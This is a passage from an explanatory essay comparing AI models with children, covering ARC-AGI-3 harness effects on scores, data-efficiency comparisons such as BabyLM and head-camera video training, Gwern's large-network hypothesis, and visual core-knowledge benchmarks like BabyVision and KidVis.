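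A score of 100% does not represent an average player, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who gave up on it. At least some people solved each game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

### What the harness contributes

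The Standard harness keeps any notes the model writes in its replies, but not its private reasoning. In July, OpenAI found that without this reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol lost its early observations.

OpenAI reran the public games, keeping Sol's reasoning between moves and using compaction instead of deletion. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation and designed the benchmark, accepted the principle. He considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark.

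The Provider Adapter harness applies this principle by giving Astra the same two features, which raised its best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. In runs where Astra solved a game with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 35.2% in the Standard harness. Astra should have little private reasoning to keep at that setting, so compaction or another part of the adapter probably explains much of the difference.

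The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and it tests whether a model can tell which discoveries are worth writing down. Astra did this well, inventing a shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

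Scores from different harnesses shouldn't be compared, though people often did so in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted jump from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9% uses a different harness for each model. With the Standard harness for both, the jump is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

Software written for particular games can raise a model's score on those games without helping it on others. In *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but Opus scored 0% on another game with or without it. The first result shows that the model could read the screen and use the controls. It lacked a strategy, and the one people had supplied didn't carry over to the other game.

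ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, and it said at the launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove it. The games are small and involve no chance, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. A new job has none of these simplifying features, and it may not be clear what counts as success.

### How much of the rise comes from scale?

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% about three months later. The scores rose much too fast to credit scale alone. Frontier developers publish too little about their models' size and training for outsiders to separate the effects of each.

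Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company could have used reinforcement learning on lookalike puzzles. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement. The article also reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move in a game built from common mechanics, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

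That pattern fits practice on similar tasks better than a general gain in the ability to explore, though one private benchmark isn't enough to be sure. ARC Prize's interpretation is that Opus 5 reasons better, but the foundation has seen signs of training on its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning, although the code wasn't in the prompt.

Supporters of scaling could answer that the practice carried over, as Amodei expects, because the semi-private games were new to the models and the foundation designed them to differ from the public ones. The disagreement is therefore about how broadly the skill transfers, and Witness suggests that it was still fairly narrow in July.

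The foundation's competition for outside teams requires systems that can run offline, which rules out calling a commercial frontier model. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, 1.4 points ahead of the runner-up. These scores aren't comparable with Astra's, because the competition uses a different set of hidden games and allows software designed for the benchmark. Still, good engineering can evidently make up for a large disadvantage in scale on this kind of problem.

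GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes. OpenAI said that the largest model carried out part of the smallest one's training, so comparing the three may not isolate the effect of scale.

### When the game ends

In the published tests, an agent carries its discoveries from level to level within a game but starts each new game without them. The scores therefore don't measure whether an agent would explore its fiftieth game better than its first. The human testers had a small advantage because they played several games in a row and could learn what such games tend to be like.

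The benchmark would suit this kind of test. Its designers checked that the games were distinct, and considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. An agent could therefore rarely reuse the rules of an earlier game, so to improve over a long series it would have to learn general habits of exploration. When Qin and colleagues kept agents' memories between research problems, the main benefit was a faster start.

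The agents also don't choose their own goals. They have to find out what winning means in each game, which is hard, but they know there is a way to win and that they should look for it. A child with a new toy hasn't been told to look for anything. Learning-progress exploration is meant for that situation, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

### Children, adults and models with the same puzzle

Psychologists test exploration with a simple game that both people and language models can play. A machine lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it, and the player has to find out which blocks are blickets. Suppose block D does nothing alone, but D and F together light the machine. Most adults conclude that F is the blicket. But it may take both blocks to light the machine, and trying F alone would show which is true.

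Children can be better than adults at considering that blocks might work only in combination. In *When Children Are Better (or at Least More Open-Minded) Learners Than Adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) first showed children and adults a set of blocks that followed this unusual rule. Four- and five-year-olds then applied it to new blocks more readily than adults did.

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models a version of this task in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*. The models chose which blocks to try. They did well when any single blicket was enough to activate the machine but had trouble when it needed a combination, and their conclusions were more like adults' than children's. The bias appeared in models of different sizes and families, so scale didn't remove it. It shrank considerably when the researchers had the models list possible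 rules and eliminate those that the evidence contradicted.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared models with people in Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. All the models except o1, an early reasoning model, did worse than people. The weaker models mainly tried combinations whose results were uncertain, while people also favoured elements likely to open up many further combinations.

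Both studies used models that are now old, and Astra's results make it likely that current ones would do much better. The o1 result also supports this, because it suggests that training a model to reason before it acts can improve its exploration. Little Alchemy 2 is also a less demanding test of exploration than ARC-AGI-3, because a player who knows that fire heats water can guess some answers without experimenting.

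Exploring well can take more moves. In *Children Are More Exploratory and Learn More Than Adults in an Approach-Avoid Task* (2022), Liquin and Gopnik gave players a choice between collecting safe rewards and trying options that risked a loss. Children tried more of the risky options than adults and learned more about how the task worked. ARC-AGI-3's scoring would penalise them for the extra moves. A closer test of childlike exploration would let agents play freely in a game with no goal, then set them several unexpected goals and count only the moves they took to reach those goals.

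## How much data a human-like learner needs

Children learn a great deal from little experience, even when someone else chooses what they experience. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child can acquire a language from less than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much. Recent models train on even more. But networks can learn much of grammar and some basic visual abilities from roughly as much data as a child gets, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the ability.

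### Counting words and tokens

If a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, they will have heard 24 to 84 million by age twelve, so 100 million is a generous allowance. Four tokens cover roughly three English words, so 24 million words are about 32 million tokens, and 100 million words are about 133 million. The table divides each model's training tokens by these two token counts.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Compared with 100 million words | Compared with 24 million words |
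|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.4 | 10,000 times | 44,000 times |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 | 41,000 times | 170,000 times |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 15 | 110,000 times | 470,000 times |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 33 | 250,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Patel doesn't say how he arrived at his figure that models are a millionth as sample efficient as people during training. In the table, the ratio of a model's data to a child's reaches a million only for the model trained on the most text and the child who heard the least language. For Olmo 3, the ratio is between 41,000 and 170,000.

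These ratios also ignore how much each learner learns from its data. DeepSeek-V4 and a twelve-year-old end up knowing different things. The model's training text covers law, medicine, programming and many languages, and no person could answer questions across all of it. A fair comparison would measure how much data each learner needs to reach the same level in one ability. That ratio could be small for grammar, and it can't be calculated for an ability that no model has reached.

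### What the word count leaves out

Children also see, touch things and talk to people. Language models get much more language than people do and much less of every other kind of data (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026, *LEVANTE-bench*).

Vision could close the gap or hardly affect it, depending on how many pictures per second we count. Suppose a picture is worth 1,000 tokens and a child is awake for ten hours a day. At one picture per second, the child takes in about 13 billion tokens a year and 160 billion by the age of twelve, a thirty-fifth of Olmo 3's pretraining data. At 30 pictures per second, the total is 4.7 trillion, nearly as much as Olmo 3's, but most of those pictures are almost identical to the one before.

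Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, rejects the higher kind of count for this reason. He adds that deaf and blind people often have normal reasoning ability despite receiving far less sensory data, and that adding images to a model's training hasn't greatly changed how fast it improves with more data. But the argument about blindness shows only that a child can do without one sense. A blind child still handles objects, acts on the world and talks to people, and a text model does none of this during pretraining.

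Gwern also doubts that children's efficient learning comes from choosing their data well, since many of them watch the same video hundreds of times. As a boy, he spent weeks making Mario jump into a pit because he liked the sound. But the studies of infants' attention described earlier suggest that children choose better, at least over a few minutes.

Evolution gives children a head start, but the genome holds far less information than a large language model's weights. Its roughly 3 billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte, while the weights of the larger Olmo 3 take up about 64 gigabytes at the usual precision. Genes therefore can't store anything like an adult's knowledge, but they could specify how to wire a brain, what to pay attention to and how to learn. Good instructions of this kind might greatly reduce the data a child needs.

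### The price of a lower loss

The scaling law shows how much data a lower loss costs. With the refitted constants, before rounding, its data penalty, B/D^β, shrinks like this:

| Training tokens | Data penalty | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 133 million (100 million words) | 2.22 | |
| 1.33 billion | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| 13.3 billion | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 133 billion | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1.33 trillion | 0.077 | 0.10 |
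| 13.3 trillion | 0.033 | 0.044 |

The first tenfold increase costs 1.2 billion tokens and lowers the loss by 1.27. The last costs 12 trillion tokens and lowers it by 0.044. Halving the penalty always takes about 6.7 times as much data, because 2^(1/0.366) is 6.7. (The runs behind the formula used 5 to 500 billion tokens, so only the two middle rows fall within that range.)

Much of the late improvement probably comes from rare material. Common grammatical patterns occur on every page, so they appear thousands of times early in training. If a fact appears once in every billion tokens, it takes 10 billion tokens to appear ten times. Learning many such facts lowers a model's next-token loss, but a child never learns most of them.

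The constants describe Transformers that learn by predicting the next token. Another kind of learner could have different ones, so they are weak evidence of how much data language learning requires in principle. A learner with the same B but an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.366 would reach a penalty of 0.077 after about 740 million tokens instead of 1.33 trillion, an 1,800-fold reduction. Nobody has built such a learner for text. Olmo Hybrid's new design roughly halved the data needed to reach one exam score, a useful but far smaller reduction.

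### Training on a childhood's worth of words

The BabyLM challenges test how much a network can learn from text containing about as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the fourth challenge. The Strict track allows up to 100 million words, and Strict-Small up to 10 million. A new multilingual track allows a 100-million-word mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. The organisers supply a corpus in which a little over a quarter of the text is speech addressed to children. The rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and recorded conversation. Teams can also use their own text.

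Since 2025, the organisers have also limited how many words a model may process in training, counting repeats. The limit is 1 billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, usually ten passes through the corpus. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-word article read ten times, which counts as one article but ten thousand words of exposure. Choshen and colleagues introduced the limit partly because longer training had improved scores in 2024, which favoured well-funded teams, and partly because children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times.

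One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores about 50%. Other tests cover world knowledge, keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, and understanding text after fine-tuning. The organisers score human-likeness separately. For example, they check whether people read more slowly at words the model finds improbable, and whether the model learns words in roughly the order children do.

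*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 challenge, which included 32 models. The table lists the prizewinners in the two main tracks and two baselines the organisers trained for comparison.

| Training words | System | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Simple Diffusion (won on language tasks) | 58.4 | 12.6 |
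| 100 million | CLASS-IT (won on human-likeness) | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| 100 million | GPT-BERT baseline | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| 100 million | GPT-2 baseline | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| 10 million | AMLM-Hard-Decay (won on language tasks) | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| 10 million | MoEP (won on human-likeness) | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| 10 million | GPT-BERT baseline | 57.3 | 9.5 |
| 10 million | GPT-2 baseline | 49.1 | 19.8 |

GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words using the text on either side. Trained on 10 million words, it did better on the language tasks than GPT-2 trained on 100 million. A better training method therefore made up for a tenfold difference in data, at least against an old design that the organisers had not refined much. With ten times the data and a network four times as large, GPT-BERT scored only 5.7 points higher.

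Most of the successful entries also changed what the network had to predict. AMLM-Hard-Decay hides the words the model currently predicts least well, so training concentrates on those. Simple Diffusion also learns by restoring hidden words. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), the winners of all three tracks were encoder-only networks, which use the words on both sides of a hidden word, although a model that reads only forwards came third overall. Next-token prediction may be an inefficient way to learn from a small corpus, even though it suits a chatbot that has to write.

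Progress on Strict, the larger English track, has been slow. No 2025 entry beat GPT-BERT on the language tasks. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the fourth challenge's leaderboard was 80.75% as of 6 May 2026, before the challenge closed.

The models still learn a lot of grammar from 100 million words. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the 2025 models were comparable on BLiMP to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on vastly more text. Patel's figure of a millionth is therefore much too pessimistic for this ability. However, BabyLM models have the advantage of reading their training text up to ten times, and Wilcox (2025) cautions that they don't yet learn language through mechanisms that are plausible for people.

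The models do much less well at understanding and using language, and they fall short of people on comprehension tests for which they are fine-tuned. A study by Askari and colleagues, which won an award at the 2025 workshop, found that models trained on 100 million words were far behind children at recognising when a speaker breaks an unwritten rule of conversation, such as the rule that remarks should be relevant.

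Models trained on so little data also don't learn robustly in context. Charpentier and colleagues considered putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, but found that the models couldn't use them reliably. They cite work by Olsson and colleagues in which induction heads, the network components needed for in-context learning, formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 19 to 38 times our generous estimate of the words heard in a childhood. Children can learn from a few examples after hearing far fewer words, though a developer has to do this training only once.

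The challenges have also had tracks for models that learn from pictures or feedback. In one 2025 entry, a Llama model scored a smaller model's stories for coherence, readability and creativity, and the smaller model learned from the scores. But no entry that learned from a teacher outperformed the text-only entries in the Strict track, and no entry that used pictures beat the organisers' baselines. Choshen and colleagues therefore merged both tracks into the main ones for 2026. These were weak tests of what children gain from sight and conversation. Only one team entered the picture track in 2025, and the image features the organisers supplied may have held its model back. A score for a story is much less informative than a parent's reply.

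### Child-like ordering

Parents speak simply to babies and use harder language as the children grow, so many BabyLM teams have tried curriculum learning, which presents easy text first. It was the most popular approach again in 2025, but its results have been disappointing. Charpentier and colleagues report that changes to the training objective or the architecture worked better, as in earlier years. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), by a participant in the 2024 challenge, is more positive about borrowing from human language learning in general, but that covers many ideas besides ordering text by difficulty.

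The failure has several possible explanations. Ranking text by sentence length or word frequency may poorly reflect what a network finds difficult. A network that sees easy text first may also forget some of it later. And a fixed curriculum doesn't adjust to what a particular learner already understands, as a parent does with a child.

Abilities can emerge in stages even when the training data aren't presented in stages. On a test of forming the past tense of invented verbs, the 2025 models didn't start improving until they had trained on 10 to 50 million words. Such a sudden improvement would fit developmental learning, but the network may simply have needed enough examples of the rule.

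### Learning from a child's point of view

Text is only a small part of a child's experience, and researchers can now record some of the rest with cameras on children's heads. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from one child's camera, and it learned to match some common words with pictures. The 2025 version of BabyView, a newer collection, has 868 hours of video from 34 children between about five months and five years old.

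Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on these recordings without any labels. It gets two frames, less than half a second apart. The first is complete, but about 90% of the second is hidden, and the network has to fill in the missing part:

(f₁, f₂ with 90% hidden) → f̂₂, with loss = ‖f₂ − f̂₂‖²

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two frames and f̂₂ is the network's prediction of the second. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network can use the few visible patches of the second to work out what has moved.

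Once the network is trained, researchers can extract other information from it by changing the input slightly. For example, given a picture of a cup on a table, they can move one small patch of the cup and have the network predict the rest of the scene. If it has learned that objects move as a whole, the rest of the cup moves too and the table stays still. Comparing this prediction with one in which nothing moves gives the cup's outline. To judge depth, they compare the views from two side-by-side cameras, because nearby objects shift more between the views than distant ones.

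The network judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy. Its tracking of points in real video was competitive with that of systems trained on labelled data, and it came close to several of them at outlining objects. It got almost every category right on short tests of physics, such as whether an object moves when a hand pushes it. A version trained on about 7,000 hours of much more varied video did only somewhat better overall.

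Then Aw and colleagues used only 132 hours from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. At ten waking hours a day, that is about 13 days of experience, or 2% of what the child saw between those ages. The network did about as well on most tests. The data gap that Patel describes doesn't exist for these abilities.

They also trained a version on that child's recordings in a single pass, in order of age, shuffling the clips only within periods of up to a day. It did about as well as the version trained on shuffled data. The child-like ordering didn't help, but it also didn't cause serious forgetting, which is encouraging for learning from experience as it arrives. However, the child's surroundings probably changed much less over those 21 months than an employee's tasks might.

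The training method mattered a great deal. Hiding 45% of each frame gave the network the same total amount of information but made it perform substantially worse. The network also complicates LeCun's case against predicting pixels, because it predicts pixels and still beat a version of V-JEPA 2, Meta's model that predicts representations, on the physics tests after both were trained on the same children's videos. The comparison is less even on the other visual tests, because researchers had designed a way to extract answers from the new network but had to improvise one for V-JEPA 2.

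The network is a Transformer, so the experiment doesn't support the third camp's call for a new architecture. It suggests that changing the training task can sometimes save more data than enlarging the network. But people wrote the procedures that turn the network's predictions into outlines and depths. Aw and colleagues propose that evolution might have built something similar into the brain, which is possible but untested.

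The abilities the network learned are also quite basic. It can't name objects, and with only two frames it can't keep track of an object that has gone out of sight. When several things could happen next, its predictions blur. Aw and colleagues compared it with computer-vision systems and didn't directly test children on the same tasks.

The network made 80% of its eventual progress on judging depth within 4.6% of training, on physics within 8.7% and on tracking motion within 17.4%, but outlining objects took 69.8%. The order partly reflects how hard each test is, as Aw and colleagues warn, even though it looks like development in stages. Depth can't really have come first, because the method for judging it depends on tracking motion.

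### Gwern's hypothesis

Gwern suggests that language models need so much more data than children because the networks are too small for what they are learning and because developers give them too much to memorise. This is a conjecture, and nobody has tested it at anything like the scale he proposes.

He starts from an effect called grokking. Researchers train a small network on part of an arithmetic table. The network soon memorises every training example but gets almost every new one wrong. If training continues long enough, sometimes with a penalty that keeps the weights small, the network can begin to answer new examples correctly because it has learned a general procedure that replaces the memorised answers.

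Gwern thinks ordinary training stops a language model at the equivalent of the first stage. The model finds a nearby solution made of memorised facts and statistical shortcuts, which works well on most text but fails in strange ways on unusual problems. He thinks the brain, which has something like 100 trillion connections and receives little data, forgets most details but reaches a more general solution. That would explain why people know much less than a language model but make fewer baffling mistakes.

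Gwern therefore proposes a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly 100 trillion, trained on roughly 100 million carefully selected words. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, would repeatedly rise and fall. High rates would throw the network out of solutions based on memorisation, which he calls catapulting, and low rates would let it settle into better ones. His largest network would have about 750,000 parameters for every token, whereas Chinchilla had 20 tokens for every parameter.

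Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 13 passes through the words would take only about as much computation as pretraining the larger Olmo 3. But the weights alone would take up about 200 terabytes of memory, and grokking can require far more than 13 passes.

The fitted scaling law counts against the idea, because it gives 133 million tokens a data penalty of 2.2 however large the network is. Gwern replies that the law comes from models trained in the usual way and may not apply to his method. He also points out that larger models learn more from each token, and that nobody knows at what size this stops. Experiments by Huang and colleagues give his idea some indirect support, since only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. But grokking is best established in small networks on artificial problems, and it may not happen with data as varied as language.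 Researchers also don't know how many artificial parameters are equivalent to one biological connection.

A single large experiment could easily be inconclusive. Gwern expects his networks to look worse than ordinary ones for most of training, so a supporter could blame any failure on stopping too soon or choosing the wrong settings. Smaller experiments could test the idea with fewer resources. He suggests training some networks on arithmetic in the usual way and others in his way, then testing both on the hardest 0.1% of problems. If he is right, his networks should improve faster on those problems as training grows, even if they are worse on average. Researchers could then examine the weights to see whether the networks had learned a real method of arithmetic.

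Another test uses small image classifiers, which can mistake a cat for a truck after changes to the picture that are too small for people to see. Gwern predicts that long training with a rising and falling learning rate could make even a small network resistant to these changes, which most other explanations of the weakness don't predict. For language, the most direct test would be to train increasingly large networks on the same 100 million words and measure whether they keep getting better at problems unlike those in the text. If they stopped improving well below a trillion parameters, even with his training method, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

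## Whether larger models acquire the early abilities of children

Aw and colleagues' network learned some basic visual abilities from a small part of one child's experience. Commercial models train on far more data, yet in January 2026 the best of them did worse than six-year-olds on simple picture puzzles, and larger versions of the same model did only a little better than small ones. By November, better handling of the images had closed about half the gap between models and adults on those puzzles, which suggests that a good part of the problem lay in how the models took in the pictures.

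### How infants show surprise

Infants can't explain what they expect, so psychologists show them two similar events, one possible and one impossible, and time how long they look at each. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman let five-month-olds watch a screen swing back and forth like a drawbridge until they lost interest. The researchers then put a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the impossible one, it swung through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already lost interest in the same swing before the box was added. They seemed to expect the hidden box to still exist and to block the screen.

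Looking time is a crude measure, because infants may also look longer at something that is familiar or moves more. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites one study in which a finer measure, the part of the scene infants looked at, revealed a sensitivity that their total looking time had missed.

Such experiments led Spelke and others to propose that infants have core knowledge of objects, number, space and other people. Researchers disagree about whether this knowledge is innate. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) describes two findings that favour the innate view. Children's brains seem to have specialised networks for number, navigation and reasoning about other minds, and even people in very remote cultures have the same abilities. Other researchers think infants learn these things early.

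Abilities that appear in early infancy may still be learned. A five-month-old who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 1,200 hours to watch things fall, stop and reappear, and specialised brain networks could develop through that experience. But children have core knowledge before they have language, so they can't have learned it from descriptions, as a text model must.

A network with the right experience might learn core knowledge if infants learn it, but if evolution supplies it, developers may have to supply something similar. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued against building in simple ideas about space and objects, because he thinks general methods will find better ones. Luo and colleagues think the current architecture could acquire core knowledge, and propose generating large amounts of training data to teach it.

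### A cup, a newspaper and an apple core

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects puzzles that people can solve mostly by looking. One picture shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, with a winding line from each to one of three coloured bins. The lines cross, and the solver has to say which bin each object goes into. Gemini 3 Pro Preview traced the cup's line to the green bin, but it leads to the blue one. The model had switched lines at a crossing, and it also sent the apple core to the blue bin instead of the green.

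BabyVision has 388 questions of 22 types. To limit the help a model could get from language, the researchers discarded pictures that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on every answer.

Gemini scored 49.7%, the highest of any model tested. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 14.2%, while 16 adults averaged 94.1%. When asked to count the blocks in a stack, including hidden ones, the adults were always right and no model scored above 22%.

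Children took a shorter version with 20 questions. Gemini scored higher than typical three-year-olds but about 20 points lower than six-year-olds, and most of the other models scored lower than the three-year-olds. This comparison is rough because each question was worth five points and the 20 children in each age group all came from one school.

The January scores are now out of date. *ResVision* (2026), published in November, tested four models three times each on the same questions. It then changed how the images were resized and added a way to inspect parts of a picture more closely without losing the context. The table compares the models' average scores with those of the adults in the January study. The last row weights each question type by its number of questions.

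| Type of question | Adults (%) | Models, asked directly (%) | Models with ResVision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar shapes apart | 92.3 | 42.3 | 78.1 |
| Completing patterns | 97.8 | 64.1 | 90.4 |
| Picturing solid objects | 94.7 | 39.7 | 68.1 |
| Following lines | 94.6 | 40.0 | 50.7 |
| All questions | 94.1 | 44.1 | 71.5 |

The models' average gap with adults shrank from 50 points to about 23. The gap is now only seven points on patterns but still 44 on following lines. The best of the four models may be closer to adults than the average suggests. A model that succeeds once it gets a clearer view of a picture must already have been able to use the extra detail, so the January scores understated such models' ability to interpret pictures.

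### What size contributes

A second benchmark, *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found similar weaknesses. It tested 20 models on ten tasks, such as reading a clock, finding a shape hidden among crossing lines and searching a scrambled grid for numbers in order, with 50 multiple-choice questions per task. GPT-5 did best, averaging 67.3 out of 100, compared with 95.3 for children aged six and seven. The study tested only three children, which is far too few to establish what is normal at that age. Still, GPT-5 scored 48 on visual tracking and the children scored 96, and the choice of children is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

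Both benchmarks included several sizes of the same model:

| Benchmark | Model family | Parameters (billions) | Scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | Qwen3-VL Thinking | 4, 8, 32, 235 | 14.6, 13.1, 17.4, 22.2 |
| KidVis | Qwen3-VL Instruct | 4, 8, 30 | 34.3, 38.6, 36.3 |
| KidVis | InternVL3.5 | 4, 8, 14, 38 | 31.7, 30.3, 34.1, 33.8 |
| KidVis | LLaVA-NeXT | 8, 72, 110 | 23.8, 30.1, 29.8 |

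On BabyVision, a model almost 60 times as large scored less than eight points higher. On KidVis, the largest model in each family scored slightly lower than a smaller one. Wang and colleagues call this a "Scaling Law Paradox" and conclude that basic perception needs a new architecture.

That conclusion goes too far. Many of the open models did no better than guessing on KidVis's visual tracking task, and a test can't detect gradual improvement when models of every size score close to chance. GPT-4o scored 40.1 on KidVis and GPT-5 scored 67.3, so OpenAI changed something that helped a lot, whether or not it was size.

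Training on similar puzzles can also substitute for size. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,400 of them, which took about three days on eight GPUs. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1 to 17.9, slightly above that of the 32-billion-parameter version without this training. But its score on following lines fell from 10.8 to 9.6.

Size helps more with abilities that depend on language. LEVANTE-bench, which Tan and colleagues released in June 2026, uses six tests that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 took in Colombia, Germany and Canada. The researchers gave the same tests to open models with 256 million to 38 billion parameters and to three commercial models. Larger models did better on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in the final set correctly.

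By contrast, every model, whatever its size, did about as well as guessing on mental rotation. In this test, the model must pick the match for a rotated shape from two options, one of which is a mirror image. The commercial models also struggled to complete grids of abstract patterns. Tan and colleagues point out that specialised vision networks can do mental rotation very well, so the task is not beyond neural networks in general.

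### Twelve abilities and a test for shortcuts

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence about model size. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, they tested 230 models on 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, arranged in the order in which the psychologist Jean Piaget thought children acquire them. For each ability, they fitted a straight line to the models' accuracy against model size. The table shows eight of the abilities, from earlier to later.

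| Ability | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) | Gain with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 | Small |
| Knowing that an object's appearance can change while the object stays the same | 90.7 | 81.2 | 87.8 | Large |
| Intuitive physics | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 | Small |
| Working out what someone else can see | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 | Negative |
| Knowing that spreading out a row of coins adds no coins | 88.9 | 70.0 | 78.4 | Small |
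| Understanding intentions | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | Large |
| Mechanical reasoning | 87.7 | 77.5 | 85.1 | Large |
| Choosing a tool | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 | Large |

Seven of the nine abilities that children acquire earlier improved significantly less with model size than the three that children acquire later. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at working out what someone else can see.

That last result needs checking. Most models in the published scores did badly at taking another person's perspective and well at understanding intentions, but seven of the listed open models had the opposite profile. One of them, QVQ-72B, scored 83% on perspective and 31% on intentions. The split is so sharp that it could come from a labelling mistake in part of the results.

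Li and colleagues also tested whether models get the right answers for the wrong reasons. For 45 of their questions, they altered the picture so that the same question had the opposite answer. For example, if a photograph shows a bridge that looks narrower in the distance and the question is whether it really gets narrower, a model could answer "no" because it understands perspective or because bridges rarely get narrower. If the altered picture shows a bridge that does taper, only a model that understands perspective will get both right.

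Unlike people, almost no model did equally well on the two versions. Some of the largest and strongest, including GPT-4o, did well on the original pictures but worse than chance on the altered ones. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in KidVis, where models shown a cat with five legs often answered four. The paired test has only 45 pairs across 12 abilities, too few to show where models rely most on shortcuts, but it does show that a high score on familiar pictures can be misleading.

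The newest models in the study by Li and colleagues date from early 2025, and later results weaken the study's claim that scaling can't provide core knowledge. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's games, which a model with no grasp of how objects behave could hardly have done. But those games involve little fine visual detail, and newer models still have trouble with detailed pictures and spatial tasks, including mental rotation and following lines.

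### Surprise in video models

Researchers can also test video models in much the same way as infants. For V-JEPA, the video version of LeCun's proposal, surprise is the error in its prediction of what comes next. The score for a matched pair of videos is

S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

where E is the average error. A positive score counts as correct. This depends on the assumption, set out in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), that a model whose predictions capture real physics will find plausible videos less surprising.

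In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA models trained on large collections of ordinary video could tell possible events from impossible ones in several categories, without training for the task. This is good evidence that a network can acquire some of these expectations just by watching. A harder test, IntPhys 2, followed, with moving cameras, changing light and shadows, and objects that pass behind each other naturally. V-JEPA models did much worse on it, including one trained on recordings from head cameras worn by three children.

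Xu and Cai examined whether the model's surprise occurs in the right place. They marked where and when each impossible event becomes visible and scored only those parts of the video. In one pair, the marked area gave a positive score of 0.069, which counts as correct, but the average over the whole picture was −0.017, so the usual method would have counted the model as wrong. In another pair, the whole picture gave a barely positive score but the marked area gave a negative one, so the model's correct result was accidental.

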